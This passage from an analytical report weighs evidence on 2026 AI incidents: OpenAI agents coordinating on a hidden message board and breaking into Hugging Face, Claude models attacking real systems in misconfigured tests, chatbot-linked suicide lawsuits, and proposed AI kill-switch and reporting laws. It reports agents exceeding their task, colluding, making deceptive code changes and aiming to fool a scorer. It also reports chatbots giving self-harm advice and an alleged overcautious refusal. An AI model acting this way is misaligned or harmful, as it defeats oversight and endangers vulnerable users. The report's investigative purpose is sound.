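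The agents' instructions were to use only the intended flaw, and the transcripts show they recognised that the attack was outside their task. That counts as misalignment, since they knew they were going against what OpenAI wanted. It is less clear why they had become willing to do so. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

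A chain of thought can also be vivid without being very informative. When one agent found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This is excellent evidence of when the agent found the board, but much weaker evidence that it felt anything.

### How independent was the investigation?

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance. One of these, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

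OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving one another messages in training since May, so the transcripts start well after the practice began, much as the McMartin tapes start after parents had questioned their children. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the company's own investigation. The researchers' report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well or badly.

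OpenAI had the right to remove any information that was not already public. For commercial reasons, it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, and the researchers paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so. Readers cannot check that statement, but making it is much better than leaving cuts unmarked. The researchers also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their main findings.

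The records had gaps. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way could easily make the agents seem more preoccupied with Hugging Face than they were. After the researchers objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

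The researchers tested how complete this larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset. The researchers therefore estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries.

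The transcripts also gave only approximate times for the start and end of a session, and none for the actions in between. The researchers reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The reconstructed times are good enough to establish that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but they would be unreliable for deciding which of two agents acted first if they acted only minutes apart.

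The researchers could not rule out that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, one day after agents gained powerful access to the system that stored the board, and the researchers had no transcripts from 19 July. They thought this kind of tampering unlikely, since they saw no successful attempt and little reason for agents to try.

### AI analysts with poor judgement

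Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

They made some serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers also misunderstood some things. They thought "PHASEONE", a name that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent.

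The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it sound harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to look again, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

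Wijk and colleagues found no case of an analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have caught one. They thought the errors could have made the agents seem more innocent than they were, or more impressive and better organised. The second possibility matters for anyone who quotes the report to show how well agents can cooperate. The researchers defend the method by saying they could not have done the work in the time without it, which is clearly true, but a longer investigation, or analysts built on another company's model, would have been safer. Hugging Face's work partly makes up for this, because it used a different model, GLM-5.2, to read different records and produced a broadly compatible account of the break-in.

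A later investigation relied even less on OpenAI. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, used only material that the agents had left on public websites. Its eight authors pieced together more than 80,000 fragments of attack code. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own records, but it had not known about this collection, which had been public for over two months. Because the material duplicated what Hugging Face already had, the larger number does not mean that the company's count of 17,600 actions was badly wrong.

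The published account also omits passwords, personal details and, at Hugging Face's request, information about the company's internal systems. Publishing everything would have let outsiders check more of the work but might have helped future intruders. Redaction is therefore not suspicious in itself, provided someone trustworthy has seen the full record.

After these checks, the central claims look secure. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part, and they coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. Hugging Face's logs and the public traces support the first claim independently of OpenAI. Claims about the number of agents and what they were trying to achieve depend much more on data that OpenAI supplied.

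### The German wiki: an attribution without the developer's logs

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) reported the 18,000 agent posts, most of them on the German programmers' wiki, DSEWiki. The agents had apparently been allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. They used the wiki to share answers to timed research tasks, among other things. Von Arx and colleagues thought these were probably not the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

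The researchers had none of OpenAI's records, but the wiki's were enough to establish the order of events. According to Xinhua's summary, *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May, and began coordinating on a large scale on 16 June.

Several clues suggested that the agents were OpenAI's. About 98.5% of their edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but this is weak evidence by itself because many companies rent computers from Azure. Many agents used names that referred to OpenAI, though anyone could have chosen those names. The wiki had also received visits from addresses associated with OpenAI. This is stronger evidence, although the visitors could have been curious employees who had nothing to do with the site. A hoaxer would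 have needed to produce thousands of posts about plausible test questions over several weeks, and also to attract OpenAI's attention. The researchers concluded that these were "likely" OpenAI's internal agents, which was about as strong a conclusion as the evidence allowed.

OpenAI at first said that it had not had a chance to review the report and could not respond meaningfully. Three days later, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had acknowledged its agents used the wiki to coordinate. OpenAI, which could check its own logs, thus confirmed an attribution that outsiders had made from public evidence.

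The researchers acknowledged that without the agents' chains of thought, they could not settle what the agents were trying to do beyond passing their tasks. They also said they did not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They believed that OpenAI had discovered the board and kept quiet. Visits from a company's addresses suggest that someone there had noticed, but cannot show who knew, how much they understood, or why they said nothing in public. An investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages to find that out.

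The great advantage of the open evidence was that other people could test it. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), an independent German researcher was following up the report within hours, and volunteers later found more sites that agents had used. Three days after Nolan reported the acknowledgement, Axios still described the wiki's agents as "believed to be" OpenAI's.

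Public databases varied in how well they recorded the case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI" and notes that the company disputed the word "hacking". No log can resolve that dispute, because it is about what to call the activity. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry written by AI, wrongly dated the events to the spring of 2024. The wiki had accurate dates, but anyone who used the entry to chart incidents by year would put this one two years too early.

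### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic had excellent access to the evidence but little independence. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and left them connected to the internet. In one incident Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

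Logs from the outside systems could show that a break-in had occurred, but not what the models had been told. This matters because a model that notices signs that a company is real and continues attacking it is much more worrying than one that attacks by mistake because it has good reason to think the company is fictional.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was closer to the second case. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, which Anthropic called misaligned. That label slightly overstates the evidence if misalignment requires a model to know that it is acting against its developer's wishes, because a reckless model may never have decided whether the target was real. Still, the admission was damaging for Anthropic to publish about its own product.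 The company could have blamed everything on the faulty configuration, so its admission is more credible than a denial would have been.

Anthropic also found no attempt by a model to conceal its actions in the four incidents. This finding favours the company, and because it reports an absence, it is only as reliable as the search behind it. To check it, an outside reviewer would need the complete transcripts, an account of how Anthropic chose and searched them, and permission to look for undisclosed incidents. The victims' logs could confirm the dates and the damage but would be of little use for checking whether a model had tried to hide its actions from Anthropic.

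## Does a chat transcript show that a chatbot caused harm?

When someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the transcript often survives. The family and the company may agree that it is accurate but disagree about whether the chatbot caused the death. An American court faced a similar question in 1990, when two families blamed a heavy metal record.

### The Judas Priest trial

On 23 December 1985, Raymond Belknap, 18, and his friend Jay Vance, 20, attempted suicide in Sparks, Nevada, after listening to an album by the British band Judas Priest. Belknap died at once, and Vance survived with severe injuries until 1988. According to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), lawyers brought a product liability suit against the band and CBS Records, claiming that one song contained seven hidden commands to "do it".

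The trial concerned only these subliminal messages, which listeners supposedly absorb without noticing. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reported that the judge, Jerry Carr Whitehead, had already ruled that the First Amendment protected the audible lyrics. He did not extend that protection to hidden messages. University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?* explains that he reasoned that people cannot argue with a message they do not know they have heard. The families' lawyers also claimed that the music contained satanic incantations when played backwards.

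Whitehead, who heard the case without a jury, accepted that the "do it" sounds were on the record, though listeners could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them. He concluded that they were a chance combination of noises. He also found that research had not shown that subliminal sounds could drive anyone to suicide, and that other factors could explain what the two men did. He ruled for the band because the families had not proved that the sounds had any effect. The band's singer, Rob Halford, told Ultimate Classic Rock that he was dissatisfied because the judge had merely found the case unproved. Halford's reading of the ruling was fair, but civil courts rarely go further than that in a defendant's favor.

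Lanning cited the suit in his *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* as an example of people blaming a symptom. He thought a teenager's deep involvement in satanism was usually a sign of trouble, not its cause. He quoted Anthony Pratkanis, an expert witness for the defence, who said the two had lived with drug and alcohol abuse, family violence and unemployment. These problems got little attention at the trial or in the press because people were looking for hidden messages.

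This defence is harder to use for a chatbot than for a record. Every buyer of the album heard the same sounds, while a chatbot responds to what one person has just written, and the user reads its replies consciously. In *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window*, the blogger llwyrnsloop argues that many fears about chatbots repeat the old fears about heavy metal, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect because "AI talks back".

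### Raine v. OpenAI

A family that blames a chatbot for a death usually makes three claims: that the chatbot wrote certain words, that it should not have written them, and that the person would otherwise have lived. A complete transcript can show what the chatbot wrote. Whether the chatbot should have written it depends partly on what the company knew and what safeguards it could have used. Whether the person would otherwise have lived is much harder to establish, because most of what affects a person's life happens outside the chat. An investigator can rerun the model from an earlier message but cannot find out how the person would have responded to a different reply.

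Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *Complaint* (2025) made seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the lawsuit, he began writing about suicidal thoughts in December and asked about methods, and ChatGPT gave him details. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. After he attempted suicide in March, it advised him on hiding the signs. His parents also allege that it isolated him from the people who loved him. If these extracts are accurate, ChatGPT plainly should not have given some of those answers.

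OpenAI told the court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In its defence, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts he had several years before he first used it.

Both sides have used numbers that are easy to misread. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The chatbot may have kept raising the subject, but its total could also include replies that urged him to call a crisis line. OpenAI's count of referrals may overstate how much the chatbot helped, since a referral does little good if dangerous information follows it. To find out how the conversations went, someone would have to read them in order and classify each reply, preferably without knowing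 which side had hired them.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. These flags are better evidence about the company's responsibility than about the cause of death. They suggest that software detected the danger while Adam was still alive, though they do not show that any employee read the messages.

The parents' lawyers chose the extracts for the complaint, and OpenAI chose others for its reply. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family's quotations were "selective portions" that needed more context, but did not call them false. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the judge could read them but the public could not. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had decided to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

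Even the full transcripts leave out Adam's conversations with his family, friends and doctors. They show that he told ChatGPT about earlier suicidal thoughts, but confirming that he had those thoughts would take medical records or accounts from people who knew him at the time. The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to. It therefore had a late chance to help him, but the order of events alone does not show that it caused his death.

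In a *News Alert* (2025) about their amended complaint, the family later alleged that, before Adam's death, OpenAI had twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. They argued that this was intentional misconduct and not just recklessness. The evidence for this would have to come from OpenAI's policy documents and internal messages, because a chat transcript cannot show why a company changed its rules.

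In February 2026 a California court ordered that *Raine* and similar suits proceed together in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would free the company from the stricter rules for defective products. The litigation has not yet established what caused Adam's death.

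### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In the last exchange quoted in her complaint, a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* asked him to "come home" to it. When he wrote openly about suicide in an earlier conversation, the same character told him not to hurt himself. The later message is therefore ambiguous. The software may just have been continuing a romantic story, but a company that sold such stories to a boy who had mentioned suicide could have foreseen that he might understand "home" differently.

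According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. At that early stage, a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. A settlement is poor evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win. Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

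### Who raised the idea first?

A transcript can help establish cause when it shows where an idea came from. The Wee Care transcripts, for example, showed that an investigator had mentioned the fork before the child did. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. Mathias had written on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers".

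The painting is valuable evidence because it suggests that the language of the chats had entered his life outside them. But according to the family's lawsuit, he also told ChatGPT that he was reading about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, so he could have found the same ideas there. The family alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential themes without prompting. Anyone with the full transcripts can check that by seeing who raised each theme first. They would still need to work out whether the chatbot turned his interest in philosophy into despair or he was already in despair when he became interested.

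The same difficulty arises with delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Even if he already held that belief, months of agreement from ChatGPT could have strengthened it. Soelberg's estate and his mother's estate have both sued OpenAI, so both may use his conversations as evidence.

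Some of the suits over violence depend less on what ChatGPT wrote than on whether OpenAI should have warned the authorities. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, seven families sued OpenAI. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that the families accuse it of negligently failing to tell the authorities. To show that a warning would have saved lives, they would need evidence of what the police would have done with it. Later suits allege that public relations officials overrode a recommendation by OpenAI's safety team to report the account, which OpenAI disputes, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what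 the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

Victims of violence also seldom have the transcript, because the conversations are in someone else's account. In one case, a woman said her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a judge had to order OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs.

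### What research has found

Clinicians have described patients whose delusions developed during heavy chatbot use. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medication and continuing to use chatbots. The case makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but no single case can separate a chatbot's effect from those of other possible causes.

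A larger Danish study, by Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus, searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. That is fewer than one in a thousand, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate of harm, because clinicians had no routine reason to ask about chatbots. The notes cannot show what would have happened to those 38 patients if they had not used chatbots.

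OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages represented about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI classified the conversations. The estimates include anyone who showed these signs while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused them.

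Researchers can test a chatbot's answers more directly. For a RAND study in *Psychiatric Services*, researchers put each of 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 times. Fortune reported that the chatbots generally avoided the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm. The study is good evidence that the answers needed to improve, but it does not measure what happens to the people who read them or how a model behaves after months of conversation with one user.

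Controlled trials are the best way to measure effects on users, but researchers cannot ethically expose people in crisis to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use. The trial did not test whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide.

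Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems either to use a therapy chatbot or to wait. After four weeks, the chatbot users had improved considerably more, including in their symptoms of depression. The researchers had built the chatbot for treatment and monitored its messages, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of ChatGPT. But it gives some reason to think that a chatbot's words can change how a distressed person feels, and words that can relieve depression could presumably also deepen it. The families in the Judas Priest case had no comparable evidence about subliminal sounds.

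### The base-rate problem

If enough people use a chatbot, some will have a crisis while they are using it, even if the chatbot has no effect on them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week. The true rate among users may be higher or lower, because they differ from the world's population in age and nationality.

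Many of those people would probably have written to ChatGPT about their distress, so journalists could find a genuine and heartbreaking transcript every week even if ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths. But if ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, about 4,000 more people would die each year, and a few dozen lawsuits would not reveal the increase. They would not reveal a fall of the same size either, because nobody sues over a death that a chatbot helped to prevent.

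To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who use them differently, and to record those people's mental health before any heavy use began. A sudden change to a model could also help, if some users received it weeks before others for reasons unrelated to their health. Most of the data for such a study is available only to the developers.

However, base rates do not settle an individual case. Although coincidence can easily explain why a boy who died had been using ChatGPT, it cannot explain why ChatGPT advised him on hiding a suicide attempt.

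### Can a company be at fault before the science is settled?

A court can decide whether one company's carelessness contributed to one death without knowing whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause. OpenAI therefore cannot win merely by proving that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. Those thoughts still matter, because they make it more likely that he would have died anyway, and they might also show that he needed more protection.

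The Judas Priest plaintiffs made a similar argument. Ultimate Classic Rock's *The Day Judas Priest Went on Trial for Subliminal Lyrics* quotes their lawyer, Kenneth McKenna, as saying that the band should have been more careful because its audience included many troubled teenagers. The plaintiffs lost, but their argument applies better to chatbots. A record company doesn't know who is listening at a given moment, while OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages.

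Some legal claims depend even less on proving what caused a death. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded promises of safety, particularly to parents. Transcripts of dangerous answers are direct evidence for that claim, whatever happened to the users.

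The case for a safeguard can be even simpler. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager appears to be in distress. Evidence that ChatGPT sometimes answers suicidal children badly is enough to justify them, because they impose little burden and the company can adjust them if they produce too many false alarms.

More restrictive measures need better evidence. Judas Priest won, but the day after the ruling a music industry official told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the case would make artists think twice about some lyrics. llwyrnsloop complains that a recent Claude model treated her accessibility preferences as attempted manipulation, and she blames excessive caution. This is a single anecdote, but a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide with anyone could also turn away people who had nobody else to tell.

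## What did lawmakers and regulators know when they acted?

Two bills to regulate advanced AI reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies had confirmed the break-in by then, so lawmakers knew it had happened, but they knew much less about how and why.

| Date (2026) | Response | What the public could know by then |
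|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | An autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, in a hacking test with safety filters switched off |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Little more than on 21 July |
| 31 July | Campaign groups ask Congress to investigate | OpenAI had taken about a week to notice |
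| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Much the same |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish their reports | The agents' message board, the missed warnings and the agents' reasoning |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | All of the above, plus later OpenAI reports on its agents |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, wrote that outsiders in late July still did not know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, or whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. OpenAI had seen something similar in June, when staff found agents using an internal system as a message board. That discovery was one of the best arguments for a reporting law, but nobody in Congress could have used it on 23 July unless OpenAI had told them privately.

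Some official statements were also wrong. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model that was in internal testing. The announcement of the Kill Switch Act, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and did not mention the unreleased model, which nearly all the agents involved turned out to be running on. This omission matters more than Pennsylvania's error because the bill would probably not cover an unreleased model.

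### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. A press report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's admission. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, the day the attack ended and three days before Hugging Face published anything. The break-in may have determined when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it cannot have inspired the main provisions.

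The bill would require companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face break-in and an earlier episode at Anthropic. But the bill probably would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out, and OpenAI was running a test. A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". It also applies only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million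 from it in the previous calendar year, and OpenAI's research prototype had earned nothing.

A shutdown switch would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until six days after it ended. Nothing in the published reports suggests that the company tried to stop the attack and failed. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) cites Bill Gates as a critic of the idea. Gates wants compulsory monitoring instead, and said that models do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The agents had taken over a server outside OpenAI, but he was right to put monitoring first, because a company has to notice an attack before it can use a switch to stop it.

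Outside testing, the bill has the opposite problem of covering too much. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Concealing an "intention" from a monitoring system also counts. Whether an incident qualifies could therefore depend on what a model was trying to do, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

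If the Secretary decided that such an incident had occurred, the company would have to obey a shutdown order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Officials would have to verify that the company had carried out the order, but the bill does not require anyone to verify the company's incident report or the Secretary's decision that an incident had occurred. It does give the department subpoena powers, and a company under an order would have to preserve the model and its records, so an investigator could examine them later.

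### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its substance also predates the news. Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026) covered an earlier draft on 4 June, and Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of that wider framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped 22 July, so its sponsors had a day to adjust it.

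One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". Her account went no further than what OpenAI had confirmed, and the bill largely addresses her concern. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it would require a developer to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so after a case like OpenAI's, a company could argue that it had built a poor test environment but had never lost control of the model.

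A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to believe it had occurred. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within days of tracing it, so it would have met that deadline even without a law. An earlier report would have been much more useful. OpenAI found unexplained administrator access after its outage on 4 July. If that counted as loss of control, a report might have been due before the agents entered Hugging Face a week later.

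The bill also has stricter conditions for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A final order would have to state the facts behind it and the conditions for lifting it, though a provisional order would need only a preliminary basis. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this test, and a government that learned of it on 21 July would have had little reason to want an emergency order.

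### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has passed. The Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee, and LegiScan (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in Energy and Commerce. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That month the Senate blocked a separate bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install a shutdown mechanism.

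As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on incident reporting and audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal ones, but there was no new bill text by the end of the month. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in January. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

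### What companies must report, and who checks

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
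| EU AI Act: the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | 15 days |

California's law was the only American law in this table in force in July. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the break-in fell outside the law because it killed or injured nobody and happened during a safety evaluation.

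Arnold and Llerena are more cautious and probably more accurate. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. In July nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The later finding that their actions were aimed at fooling OpenAI's automated scorer strengthens the case that the law applied. It is still debatable whether the incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

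Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it knows whether it must report, even though reports are meant to help people answer those questions. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois use the same definition. The reports need to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description.

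California's officials must review each developer's report, but the law does not require them to establish whether it is accurate. The FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty to review. Usefully, it would also let a federal official require one of the largest developers, after an incident, to obtain an assessment from a licensed outside body with access to unredacted records. The bill forbids developers to make knowingly false statements in the reports they publish when they release a model. That clause does not cover incident reports, though other laws against lying to the government presumably would.

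The EU's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do more to protect the evidence. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company must investigate a serious incident itself, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for some systems and twelve for others. In practice, this seems to delay the reporting duty too, since that duty applies only to high-risk systems.

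The postponement made no difference to the Hugging Face case, because an agent taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system in this sense. A separate duty covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives their developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack to Brussels, because the Act defines a serious incident by results such as death or serious damage to property, and most of the agents ran on a model that was never on the market. The European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

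### Demands that a company cannot refuse

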